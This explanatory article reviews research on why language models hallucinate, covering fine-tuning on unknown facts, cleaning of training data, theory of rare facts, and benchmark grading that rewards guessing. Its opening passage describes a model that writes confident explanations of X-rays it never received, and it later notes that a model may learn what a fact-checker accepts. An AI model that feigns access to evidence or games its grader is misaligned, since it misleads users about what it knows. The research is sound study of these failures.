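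The super-guesser did better on questions it had not seen in training than all the leading vision models in the comparison, even though those models could see the X-rays. It also beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. Its explanations described what the X-rays supposedly showed, although it had not been given them, and Asadi and colleagues found some of these explanations indistinguishable from the reference ones.

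The way the questions were made helps explain this. They come from *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of about 696,000 questions. GPT-4o wrote the questions, answer options and explanations from radiologists' reports alone. The developers withheld the images to avoid errors in reading them. The radiologist had seen the X-ray and GPT-4o had seen the report, but the super-guesser had seen neither.

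GPT-4o also had the right answer when it wrote the wrong ones, which can leave patterns in the options. More than a third of the questions test whether a finding is absent, and an early review found that such questions often had several valid answers. From 100,000 examples, a model can learn what kind of option is usually right. Asadi and colleagues attribute the score to such cues but do not identify which ones mattered.

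The radiologists the model beat on this benchmark were three residents, doctors still training in radiology, who answered 200 questions. The best of them scored 77.27%. They chose between four options written by GPT-4o, which is very different from reading an X-ray in a hospital.

The experiment is still a striking demonstration of feigned access. In the forum example, a model without the log usually got the time wrong, but here the model is usually right about an image it never had, because the wording of the question gives away much of the answer. A reader couldn't tell from its score or its explanation that the image was missing.

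Asadi and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when vision models train with their images. If the question predicts the answer, a model can reduce its training penalty without using the picture. They call for controlled training experiments to test this hypothesis. The super-guesser does not settle it, because they report no matching copy trained with the images and none trained to say that an image was missing.

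### Cleaner examples for summaries and descriptions

When patients leave hospital, doctors write them a summary of what happened. A developer can train a model to write these summaries by pairing each one with the hospital's notes, but the doctor often knew things that the notes leave out, so the summary can contain details that the model's input doesn't support. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, stress that including such details is normal practice and usually not a mistake.

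Two senior medical students spent about 70 hours each marking unsupported facts in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by models. The researchers then removed or replaced the marked facts in the doctors' summaries. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, on the 100 original doctors' summaries and another on the cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 with five original examples in its prompt, with five cleaned ones, and with none. Each of these five setups summarised the same 20 cases.

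| Model and examples | Unsupported facts per summary | Important facts missing | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, none | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the training data reduced Llama 2's unsupported facts by about 40%. Its summaries stayed the same length and omitted no more of the important facts, so the model was not just writing less. GPT-4 did worse with five of the doctors' original summaries in its prompt than with no examples, which suggests that a capable model can learn to add unsupported facts without further training. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only 20 cases and they varied widely.

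Instead of changing the text, researchers can change the input to match it. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) worked with restaurant descriptions of one or two sentences, which crowdworkers had written from lists of facts such as name, area and price range. Up to 40% of the descriptions left something out or added something. For example, one list placed a coffee shop called Cotto by the riverside, but a worker put it in the city centre. Dušek and colleagues used a script to rewrite the lists to match the descriptions.

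The error rate is the number of added, missing and wrong facts divided by the number of facts in the list. Training a system called TGen on the corrected lists cut its error rate by 97%, from 4.27% to 0.12%. The error rate of a second system, SC-LSTM, fell only slightly, from 31.51% to 29.37%.

Almost all of TGen's improvement came from omissions, which fell from 4.11% to 0.02%. Additions were already rare, at 0.14%, and fell only to 0.10%. TGen had learned to omit facts from workers who did the same, but it had hardly learned to invent them, possibly because it chooses among its most likely sentences and any particular addition is unlikely. The study is good evidence that mismatched training data causes errors, but it provides little evidence about confabulation.

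### Deleting the words or restoring the evidence

If a model stops writing a phrase after researchers delete it from the training text, the phrase came from that text, but this doesn't prove that missing evidence caused the problem. A model that has never read "compared with the prior study" will rarely write it, even when given the prior study. The MedGemma experiment comes closer to testing the role of evidence, because it left the comparisons in the training reports and changed only the prompts. False comparisons fell by about half in one section and two-fifths in the other, a smaller effect than RadTex's 99.8% but more informative about the cause.

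The same mechanism should operate in general chatbots, since they are trained with the same kind of penalty. Hegselmann and colleagues' results with Llama 2 and GPT-4, both general models, support this. However, cleaning the training data will probably have a smaller effect on chatbots than it had on RadTex. RadTex learned to write largely from X-ray reports, so deleting a phrase from those reports left it few other places to learn it. A chatbot learns phrases like "I checked" from many kinds of text before fine-tuning begins. Llama 2 still produced 1.55 unsupported facts per summary after training on clean examples.

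Cleaning is also much harder outside a hospital. In X-ray reports, a search for a few dozen keywords finds most of the comparisons, and the patient's records often show which scan is missing. For other text, developers have no such list of what people might claim to have seen or done, and no record of what each writer was looking at.

A report on one X-ray is complete without a comparison to earlier ones, so the model can leave the comparison out. But a user who asks a chatbot whether it ran the tests needs an answer. Deleting every false "yes" from the training data would not teach the model to say "I haven't run them". To learn that, it needs examples in which the writer lacks the evidence and says so.

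## Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

A developer can put an X-ray or a log into a prompt, but most questions people ask a chatbot come without a document, so the model has to answer from facts it learned in pretraining. Schulman and Gao suspected that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer even when it doesn't know the answer. Researchers have since tested this, mostly with short factual questions, because they can check before fine-tuning which ones the model can already answer.

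### Measuring what a model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, started with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had not yet been fine-tuned. They took their questions from a public dataset based on Wikidata, which stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, one question is "Where is Paris located?", and its answer is "France". They used 12 kinds of question for training and testing, and kept seven other kinds for a separate test.

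To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question. They put the question into ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's answer when it always chose the most likely next token, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

| Category | 10 most likely answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
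|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | All correct | Any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| Maybe known | Some correct | Any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| Weakly known | None correct | Some correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

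When asked about Benedict, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts.

The method counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so it rejects some correct answers that are worded differently. Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 rejected answers and found that 90 were wrong. The unknown category also seems mostly accurate, since none of the models they later compared across categories answered more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

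### How unknown facts affect accuracy

Every training set had 6,142 questions with true answers. The researchers varied the proportion of unknown facts and kept the mix of question types the same. They trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model could reproduce every training answer.

The test questions shared no subjects or answers with the training questions, so the model could not learn the test answers from fine-tuning. If one training set led to lower accuracy than another, the model must have been failing on questions it could have answered from pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues call such failures hallucinations, whether the model has lost the fact or still stores it but no longer produces it.

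The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. When training stopped at that peak, which is called early stopping, deleting the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy. With more training, the model learned the unknown facts too, and its accuracy fell further when the training set contained more of them. Accuracy hardly fell in models trained just as long without the unknown facts, so long training alone did not cause the decline.

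A simple regression describes the pattern:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

Accuracy is a percentage. *K* is the number of known facts the model has learned to reproduce, divided by the size of the whole training set, and *U* is the same fraction for unknown facts. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

If half of the training set is unknown, then once the model can reproduce all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, *K* is 0.5 and *U* is 0.05. The equation then predicts 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.4, or about 40.1%. When the model can reproduce everything, *U* is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 36.4%. The measured figures were 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both predictions are two or three points too low, but the predicted fall of 3.7 points is close to the measured fall of 4.2.

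On the seven kinds of question not in the training data, the equation was 36.2 + 3.2 × *K* − 3.0 × *U*. The effect of learning unknown facts was less than half as large, but learning unknown locations, for instance, still made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

The researchers also trained models on one category at a time. The last column covers only the test questions that were highly known before fine-tuning.

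| Training facts | Accuracy at early stopping | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Highly known questions after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

All the scores are low because about a third of the test questions were unknown. The model trained only on unknown facts lost 11.7 points between early stopping and the end of training. Its accuracy on highly known questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%, so it was failing on facts the original model had produced every time.

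Surprisingly, training on maybe-known facts gave the highest accuracy, because it raised the score on maybe-known test questions to 69.9% at early stopping, compared with 60.1% after training on highly known facts, while barely lowering the score on highly known questions. A developer who kept only the facts a model always gets right would miss this gain. The model seems to need training in producing facts that it has stored but doesn't reliably recall.

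These results come from one model and one-line answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to longer texts with two newer models, Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. Its most effective method kept a claim in a training answer only if the model could consistently recall it before fine-tuning. This reduced factual hallucinations in biographies and other long answers, and largely preserved the models' general abilities.

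### The kind of answer a model falls back on

Accuracy on known facts does not show what a model does when it has no answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied this with Llama 2 7B. Their hypothesis starts from the training penalty. If the model can't connect an unfamiliar question to its answer, it can still lower the penalty by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions tend to look like. The result is a "blind guess" that ignores the question:

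*P*(*y*) = the distribution with the lowest total penalty over all unfamiliar training examples

When the model learns by imitation, this is how often each answer *y* occurs among those examples. The averaging is the same as in the forum example.

They tested the idea on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with answers A to D. In one training set, all four letters were equally common. In another, the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. Both models tended to pick the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the model trained on the even set spread its probability over all four letters, while the other model's probability shifted towards B and C. The training sets differed in the letters for unfamiliar questions, so a true–false balance or a preference for longer options could not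 explain the result.

For TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, Kang and colleagues sampled 12 answers from the original model and called a question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They then labelled the training questions in three ways:

- Every question had its true answer. The fine-tuned model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- Familiar questions had their true answers, and unfamiliar ones had "I don't know". The model increasingly answered "I don't know" on unfamiliar questions.
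- The same number of "I don't know" labels were spread over familiar and unfamiliar questions alike. The model still used the phrase, but no more often on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones.

The last two labellings used "I don't know" equally often, but only one linked it to what the model did not know. A developer therefore has to find out what the model knows before writing the labels. Gekhman and colleagues got a similar benefit by relabelling their unknown facts. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% both at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

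#### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

Kang and colleagues found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the blind guess is the response that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. They started with models that already abstained some of the time. Both reward schemes gave 2 points for a correct answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one. One also deducted 3 for abstaining, while the other gave 0.

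On a four-option question that the model knows nothing about, a random guess earns an average of

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

A correct answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 3. When abstaining earns 0, answering raises the expected score only if the model has more than a 60% chance of being right, because 0.6 × 2 equals 0.4 × 3. A guess with a lower chance than that scores worse than 0 on average, but better than −3. As the questions became less familiar, the models that lost points for abstaining guessed more, and those that didn't lose points abstained more.

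For longer texts, developers often use a reward model, a separate model that predicts the score. The reward model can also lack the knowledge it needs to judge a claim. If the unfamiliar claims in its training data were mostly true, it learns to give unfamiliar claims high scores, and then rewards the model being trained for making things up.

To prevent this, Kang and colleagues built what they call conservative reward models. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies and plot summaries, scored them with an automatic fact-checker, and trained a reward model based on Llama 2 7B on the results. Llama 2 makes many mistakes when it writes about unfamiliar topics, so the reward model learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of claims in the final models' writing that were true.

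| Training of the writing model | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 47% | 45% |
| Imitation, then standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Imitation, then conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

Compared with imitation alone, training with the conservative reward model led the writing model to produce far fewer false facts and as many true facts or more, so it did not improve by leaving out true facts. For the obscure puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the imitation model invented a small yellow dog that lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with conservative rewards wrote only that the show was a series of short films featuring puppets. However, the same fact-checker supplied the training scores and the final results, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the checker accepts.

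### Small models trained on larger models' answers

Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested Schulman's prediction that a small model will learn to guess if it copies a larger one that knows more. They had LLaMA 7B and LLaMA 13B each answer TriviaQA questions. If a model was right, its answer became the training label; otherwise the label was "I don't know". They then trained one copy of the 7B model on its own labels and another on the 13B model's labels.

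Over five epochs, the copy trained on the 13B labels gave 125% more wrong answers on average than the other copy. After the last epoch, it gave 1,134 wrong answers to 17,524 test questions, compared with 426 for the other copy. It also gave more correct answers (7,475 compared with 6,614) and said "I don't know" less often.

This fits the hypothesis, but it also has a simpler explanation. The larger model knew more, so its labels included fewer cases of "I don't know", and the small model may have learned to abstain less. Over all five epochs combined, training on the larger model's labels produced 3,935 more correct answers and 3,937 more wrong ones. About half of the extra answers were right, which we might also expect if the small model had become more willing to try questions it was unsure about. A control like Kang and colleagues' randomly placed labels would help separate the two explanations,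 but Wee and Baghdadi did not include one.

### A habit of answering, or damage to stored facts

One explanation for all these results is that the models learned a habit of answering without knowing, as Schulman and Gao suspected. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because performance also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. On the face of it, learning where a place is should not erase a model's knowledge of who founded a company.

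Another explanation is interference. A neural network stores many facts in the same weights, so adjusting the weights to store a new fact can disturb old ones. The model would get Milan wrong because training on other places had damaged the facts it had stored about Milan, not because it had become more likely to guess.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, designed an experiment to tell these two possibilities apart and also tested a third, that the model runs out of room for facts. They first repeated the 2024 result with the much smaller Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using 8,000 highly known facts and 8,000 unknown ones. Accuracy on other highly known facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy ended at 95.8%.

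The researchers then taught the model that invented places were in real countries. They made some names resemble those of cities by recombining pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Other names were random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place was in, and they varied the number of invented places from a thousand to a million.

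The model learned all the invented facts, whether the names in them were city-like or codes. With a million city-like names, its accuracy on real places that were not in the training data fell by 39 points. With codes as names, it fell by no more than 4 points at any scale. Pairing the names with invented countries or codes instead of real countries made little difference, with falls of 38 to 41 points for city-like names and about 4 for code names.

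If the model had run out of capacity, training on a million codes should have done similar damage. If it had learned a general habit of answering without knowledge, the codes should have taught it that habit too, because it didn't know them either.

In another test with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with pieces of code. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representations of the names were to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

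| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The representations of real places also shifted more when the model learned city-like names. This is good evidence for interference, but it does not rule out every kind of habit. A model could learn to name random countries for anything that looks like a city, and that habit would also spread more to similar names. But it does not explain as easily why answers about Milan would be affected, since the model had always answered correctly about the real places in the test.

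#### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of memory. Each subject has an internal vector *k*, each possible answer has a vector *u*, and the stored facts link the two. A training step on a new fact with answer *a* changes the score of any answer *y* for an old subject by

*η* × ⟨*u*(*y*), *u*(*a*) − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*(new), *k*(old)⟩

Here *η* is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. *ū* is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece, the step also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap between the vectors for Bergadena and Milan. A code's vector overlaps less with Milan's, so the score changes less.

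Each new fact adds a disturbance of this kind. In the model, the risk of forgetting an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old one. The risk is lower if the right answer initially scored well above the alternatives.

The researchers say that this model predicts which conditions do more damage, but not how much. Even the predicted ranking seems wrong in one comparison if we use their measured similarities as the overlap. The model predicts that a million codes with a similarity of 0.45 should disturb old facts more than 10,000 city-like names with a similarity of 0.71, but the drop was about 4 points for the codes and 10.3 for the names. The measured similarity is therefore only a rough guide to the overlap that matters.

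#### Overconfidence about strangers

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence for interference. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a birthplace, university, employer and three other attributes. A model that knows nothing about a particular person can do no better than give each employer a probability equal to its frequency in the whole population.

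Early in training, once the models began to learn facts about individuals, they also began to confidently predict wrong details about people they had never read about, though with less confidence than for people in the training data. This happened in the equivalent of pretraining, before any fine-tuning on unknown facts, and the training biographies contained no mistakes to imitate. Learning to recall facts may therefore be enough to produce some false confidence.

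Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on new people. Within a few hundred training steps, the models lost much of what they knew about the original people but had learned very little about the new ones. Mixing in the original biographies helped the models recover but did not prevent the initial loss. The attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, stayed stable. A tiny network without attention reproduced the main results, so the damage was probably in the feed-forward layers, where language models store many of their associations.

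Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a change in attention. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B facts about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about those people. When they replaced all the facts of one kind in the fine-tuning data, such as university subjects, with unknown ones, accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. This took only three epochs, so a short training run is not always safe. A few unknown facts did much more damage when the data included no known facts of the same kind.

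The fine-tuned model also paid less attention to the person's name when answering. Without the name, it can only go by the wording of the question, which would produce something like Kang and colleagues' blind guess. *PRISM* (2026) cites a similar finding by Ghosal and colleagues, that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts can lead to generic answers even when the model holds the right one. Training on some known facts towards the end restored attention to the name and reduced the errors. It is unclear why Zucchet and colleagues saw no such change, but their models were much smaller and had learned only biographies.

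#### The two explanations cover different errors

Interference explains why a model gives wrong answers about things it used to know. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors of this kind, so their experiment does not show what a model does with a question it could never answer. Kang and colleagues' results are better evidence about those questions, and they support the habit explanation. Models answered the same unfamiliar questions wrongly or said "I don't know" depending on the training labels, and damage to old facts cannot explain that difference.

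Becker and colleagues also found that restricting training answers to facts the model could recall improved its refusals on a test of unanswerable or unfamiliar questions. Preserving old facts better would not obviously have this effect. Both mechanisms probably contribute, so a developer who fixes one may still have to fix the other.

### Preventing the damage

Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to protect old facts. In self-distillation, they first trained the model for one epoch on known facts and saved a copy. They then continued with both known and unknown facts, adding a penalty whenever the model's next-token probabilities moved away from the saved copy's:

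total penalty = usual penalty + *λ* × difference from the saved copy

The constant *λ* was 1 in most experiments. The saved copy has no extra information, unlike the teacher models that could see a worked solution. With this penalty, accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points from its peak instead of 15, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Penalising changes to the weights themselves worked much less well.

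The other method is to freeze part of the model. When the researchers trained only the attention layers of the 1.5B model, it learned the question format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93.1%. This suits developers who want to change how a model answers without teaching it new facts. In two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, so the researchers had to train only one of the four sets of attention weights.

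They also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on old facts ended 7.4 points below the highest level any of the models reached. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers were trained. An AI judge rated the self-distilled model's answers about as highly as those of the model with ordinary fine-tuning. The test had only 229 facts, and ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy just 2.6 points, or about six questions, below where it had started.

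Gekhman and colleagues advise stopping training early, but the timing matters. Under ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca, accuracy on old facts peaked after the third epoch and had fallen by more than six points after the fourth. Answer quality, by the researchers' measure, was highest after the fourth, so a developer who stopped then would already have lost some of the model's knowledge.

Neither method teaches a model to say "I don't know". Self-distillation keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour, so if the saved copy always answers, the finished model will probably do so too.

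### True answers and invented evidence

In the studies that used real questions, the training answers were true as far as the researchers could tell. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using false answers because training a model to say, for example, that Barack Obama was born in London might contradict a fact it already knows rather than teach it something new. The other studies used invented people and places, so their training answers, such as that Bergadena is in Greece, did not contradict anything the model knew.

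The results therefore apply only indirectly to invented evidence. When Ben makes up a time for a job, the training penalty works exactly as it would for a true time that the model doesn't know. We might expect training on made-up answers to damage stored facts and encourage guessing in similar ways, but these experiments did not compare true answers with made-up ones.

The question-and-answer examples in these experiments also left out how the writer knew the answer. The answer to "Where is Paris located?" was "France", not "I looked it up, and it's in France". Training on unknown facts can make a model state more wrong answers, but these experiments do not measure whether it also makes the model more likely to claim that it looked something up.

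## Rare facts, grading and reward as causes of overconfidence

Pretraining and fine-tuning can both make a model err even when no training answer is false. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their 2025 preprint, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining causes errors because some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely for a model to learn them. They also argue that later training fails to remove these errors because most tests give no credit for "I don't know".

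### From judging statements to writing them

The proof links writing valid statements to judging whether a statement is valid. If a model's probabilities don't reliably separate valid statements from invalid ones, the model must also write errors.

Take a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, *V*, and errors, *E*. "I don't know" counts as valid, and the training text contains no errors. Now give the model a quiz. Half the items come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. The model "judges" a text valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Then

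rate of written errors ≥ 2 × rate of quiz mistakes − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here *δ* is the gap between how often the model writes texts above the cut-off and how often the training source contains them.

The 2 arises in each of the two ways to fail the quiz. The first is to put an error above the cut-off. The quiz contains that error with probability 1/(2|*E*|), but the model writes it with probability greater than 1/|*E*|, more than twice as often. The second is to put valid texts below the cut-off. If such texts make up 10% of the training source, they make up 5% of the quiz, because half the quiz comes from that source. If *δ* is small, about 10% of the model's own writing also falls below the cut-off. Valid texts can account for only a little of that, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest, nearly 10%, must be errors.

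The bound is useful only if there are far more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.005. For a yes-or-no question, the ratio is at least 1 and the bound gives no information, although Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple choice.

The other condition is a small *δ*, which is a weak form of calibration. Pretraining tends to reduce *δ*, because whenever it is not zero, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the texts above the cut-off together would reduce the training penalty. A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes an error, but if its training source abstains only 10% of the time, its *δ* is 0.9 and the bound no longer applies. The theorem therefore covers only models that fit their training text well. In OpenAI's post about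 the preprint, Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn the rules of spelling from many examples, but knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next person's.

Suppose a tiny training set mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, a footballer's twice, and those of two people with obituaries once each. Alan Turing's "missing mass" method estimates how often the next mention will be of someone new by removing each mention in turn and checking whether the other nine include that person. They don't for the two people with obituaries, so the estimate is two in ten. A model that matches its training source would give birthdays for people it has never read about roughly 20% of the time, and almost all of those dates would be wrong. The model may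 have memorised both obituaries perfectly, but they still indicate how many other people the training set missed.

The formal version uses the singleton rate, *s*, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. If the answers follow no pattern, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

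where |*E*| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With 100 million examples, a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates, the model must err at least 18.0% of the time, less *δ*. With a million examples the figure is 7.7%, and with ten the formula is useless. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated method exists whose error rate is about *s* × (1 − 1/(|*E*| + 1)) when every question has the same number of wrong answers, so the bound cannot be much higher.

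With Ben and the other inventors removed from the forum, 700 of the 800 posts each give a time for a job that appears nowhere else, so *s* is 87.5%. Each job has three wrong times, so the second formula gives an error rate of 87.5% × ¾, or 65.6%. The perfect imitator had the same error rate, since it gave a time in 87.5% of its texts and the right time in 21.9%. The two accounts of wrong answers are therefore less opposed than they seem, since both start from a model that matches its training text and neither needs a writer who lies.

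Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They took 20,000 true film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often each fact was repeated. They then trained models on samples of 5,000. The models wrote more false combinations when more of the facts in the sample appeared only once. Giving some training examples extra weight made the models less calibrated and reduced the false combinations, as the bound would lead us to expect. Because these models use only the previous item, they can easily attach the wrong director to a film, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect more than its size in a chatbot. Miao and Kearns also found the same relationship when they put facts into the prompts of larger language models.

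Rarity doesn't explain every error. Kalai and colleagues admit that most publications appear several times online, on web pages, CVs and other papers' reference lists, so the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations. They suggest the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They explain counting errors in a similar way. They report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads tokens and not letters. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to test, because an error that rarity doesn't predict can always be attributed to a poor model.

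*Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no prompts and no notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinated" whenever it produced a statement that was not in Wikipedia. The newer theorem covers prompts, abstention and actual falsehoods, but it still assumes that users' questions come from the same source as the training questions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, though they expect real models to make more errors because it does not hold.

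### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers train models extensively after pretraining, partly to reduce these errors. Kalai and colleagues think this training falls short because developers choose models by their test scores, and most tests count only correct answers.

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.25 on average and abstaining earns nothing. If each error costs 3 points, the guess earns

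0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 3 = −2

and abstaining, at 0, is much better. In general, if an error costs *L* points, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, that is 75%. With no penalty it is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests from influential leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little. On its ten-point scale, a response that does not help the user solve the problem, which would probably include "I don't know", scores 3 or 4, while a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. SWE-bench, a programming test, scores a faulty fix the same as an admission that the model could not find one.

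They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the test once as usual and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

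o4-mini scored higher than GPT-5-mini on ordinary accuracy but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly ahead, so its lower score in the first comparison came from abstaining, not from knowing less. GPT-5-mini was still too willing to answer. Fewer than half of its attempted answers were right, so with one point off per error it would have scored below a model that never answered.

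#### Stating the penalty in the question

Error penalties are an old idea, but the proposed "open rubric" is new. It puts the scoring rule in the question itself. For example, the rule might be that an error loses 3 points, so the model should abstain if it is less than 75% sure. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to adopt such rules because developers give little attention to separate hallucination tests.

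They tried this with four leading models of late 2025 and a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table gives average scores with and without this check, with 1 point for each correct answer.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Told to guess, no penalty | Rule stated, 1 point off per error |
|---|---|---|---|
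| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy, the check lowers every model's score even though it removes errors, so a developer watching that score would reject it. With a stated rule, the check improves all four models' scores. The middle column is less directly comparable because abstaining made no sense there, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. Without the check, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points.

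This is good evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing. It doesn't show that the scores made the models guess, because nobody trained one model for accuracy and a matching one with a penalty for wrong answers. Kang and colleagues' experiment with small models comes closer to showing this, because the models guessed more when abstaining lost them points in training.

### Objections to the grading argument

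The mathematician Wei Xing accepts the explanation but objects to the proposed solution. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, he argues that it would damage the user experience because people want confident answers to any question. He also argues that working out whether a model is sure enough takes much more computation than guessing. Commercial pressure would then favour guessing however the benchmarks were graded.

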